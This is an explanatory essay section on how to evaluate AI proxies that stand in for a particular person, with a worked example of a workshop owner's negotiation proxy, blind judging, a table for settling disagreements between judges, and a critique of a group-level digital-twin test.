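### What each judge has to gain

Some judges want a particular answer. The represented person may approve a proxy because it makes her look patient and witty. Her son, who hopes to inherit her house, may insist that she would never sell it. Her former husband, if he resents her, may rate a spiteful proxy as accurate. The vendor wants a high score because that helps sell the proxy.

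A judge with a bias may still be right. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, parents in a low mood notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour, so their reports are too negative. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that studies of this idea had methodological limitations, and that real differences in children's lives could explain the results. A depressed father might report more tantrums because his child has more of them around him. Similarly, the son's hopes for the house don't prove that he is wrong about what his mother wants, but they are a good reason to look for other evidence.

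The vendor is a harder problem because it often designs the test as well. It could report how much users like their own proxies without checking whether they would like someone else's just as much. It could also run ten tests and publish only the best result. To prevent this, somebody should set the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results. Similarly, in their study of twins that met strangers, Ye and colleagues settled the main comparison and sealed the twins' predictions before looking at how much the real people had liked each other.

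### Testing a proxy that negotiates

Suppose Nadia runs a furniture workshop and wants a proxy to bargain with timber suppliers by email while she travels. Her deputy does this now. Before testing, an independent evaluator writes down what the proxy must get right, which is mostly Nadia's decisions and instructions and, to a lesser extent, her manner.

The evaluator first withholds Nadia's 40 most recent negotiations from the developer. The proxy reads each negotiation up to a certain point, then must accept the offer, make a counter-offer or walk away. The evaluator compares its choices with Nadia's, and runs the same test on a generic model and on a twin built from another workshop owner's emails. If the proxy matches 26 of her 40 choices and the other owner's twin matches 24, the proxy may have learned nothing specific to her.

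Researchers have tested twins on held-out survey answers and on how much strangers liked each other. Ye and colleagues also recommend an own-versus-other control for any personalised twin. Applying these methods to someone's business negotiations is still only a proposal.

The evaluator then prepares four unlabelled replies to each of 30 messages from suppliers: Nadia's own, the proxy's, one from the other owner's twin, and one the deputy wrote while pretending to be Nadia. Nadia's bookkeeper, her sister and a long-standing supplier give separate judgements on whether each reply sounds like her and whether she would take that position. They don't learn who wrote what until the end. Guo and colleagues have tried blind ranking, but with only one volunteer's replies and seven acquaintances.

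The deputy serves as a human impersonator. In his original test, Alan Turing asked whether judges would be wrong about a machine as often as they were about a man pretending to be a woman. Wellyanto and colleagues adapted the test to particular people, though they set their AI against a human impersonator in only ten rounds. If Nadia's judges accept the proxy's replies as often as the deputy's, the proxy may be good enough to replace the deputy, even if it has captured little about her.

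Replying to one message is easier than bargaining over several rounds, so the proxy should also complete whole practice negotiations. People should play the suppliers, because two AI agents may not bargain as people do. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs of people who had negotiated over camping supplies, Ye and colleagues used a model to predict how much they liked each other afterwards. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.523 when it was given the real negotiations, but at only 0.159 when it was given negotiations between their AI twins. A simple statistical model that used only information from before the negotiation reached 0.227. Twins had done much better at reproducing friendly conversations between strangers. The pilot measured liking, not prices, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a bargaining test without people.

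Last, Nadia reviews the proxy's work on some new cases. She writes her own reply to each before seeing the proxy's, then compares the two alongside her past messages to that supplier. For the practice negotiations, she also sees the prices the proxy and the deputy got. Shang and colleagues tested a similar profile review with 20 employees. It highlighted in red any rating that differed from the employee's own by two points or more, showed how many examples supported each trait, and let employees flag mistakes.

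That study had no own-versus-other control. Nadia's evaluator could add one by mixing in some replies from the other owner's twin without telling her which ones they are.

### Settling each kind of disagreement

The evaluator should also decide in advance what to do if the results conflict. Nobody has tested the following rules on proxies.

| Disagreement | What to check | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
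| Nadia says a reply doesn't sound like her, but the supplier says it does | Her sent mail | The mail shows whether she writes that way, but she can still ask for another style |
| The supplier says a reply sounds like her, but her sister says it doesn't | Whether she writes differently to each of them | If she does, the supplier's view counts for emails to suppliers |
| Nadia says she would refuse an offer, but she has usually accepted similar ones | Her most recent decisions, and what is different about this offer | The record shows what she usually does, but she decides what the proxy should do from now on |
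| An AI judge rejects replies that people who know her accept | Whether its verdict changes with the order of the replies or with another company's model | Her sent mail and the people who receive it count for more on manner, and the log settles whether the proxy broke an instruction |
| Everyone likes the proxy, but the deputy got better prices | Whether both were buying the same goods on the same terms | The proxy fails unless Nadia has seen the prices and still prefers its deals |
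| Nadia and the deputy disagree about whether to press a struggling supplier for a discount | Whether they disagree about the supplier's finances or about what is fair | The accounts settle the finances, and Nadia decides what fairness requires of her business |

When the evaluator can't tell why the judges disagree, the proxy should ask Nadia before it agrees to anything of the kind they disagree about. She can also refuse to use the proxy, however well it performs.

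Even this evaluation would leave considerable uncertainty. If the proxy matches 26 of Nadia's 40 decisions, its true rate of agreement with her could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The procedure would also be far too much work for a proxy that only confirms delivery times. For that job, comparing its messages with the order book would be enough.

### A test for groups

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys thousands of people around the world about AI, has developed a more standardised test. In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a demographic profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and that group's answers to some survey questions. The model then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a chatbot. CIP compares the prediction with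 the group's real answers, and is piloting the method on its own survey data.

This is a sensible test for a government that wants to use a model to predict how rural voters would react to a climate policy. But because it tests groups, it can't show individual users whether they can trust a model as a proxy for their own interests, for example when delegating a negotiation, though CIP also presents it as a way to do that.

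Suppose 70 out of 100 workshop owners would accept a certain offer. A model that predicts 70% acceptance is exactly right about the group, even if it can't tell whether Nadia is one of the 70. If it acted as each owner's proxy and accepted at random 70% of the time, it would match the owners' choices only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always accepting would raise that to 70%, but would make the group look unanimous.

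CIP's framework covers whether a model works equally well for different populations, which Nadia's evaluation leaves out. The twins built from more than 500 survey answers were more accurate for richer and better-educated people. A vendor that tested its proxies only on such customers could honestly report a high score and still sell a poor product to everyone else.

For individuals, CIP has proposed a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if its owner can't tell its choices from ones she would have made herself. This makes the owner the only judge, and she may be an unreliable one, since people in choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. Nadia might fail to pick out the proxy's decisions only because she has forgotten many of her own.
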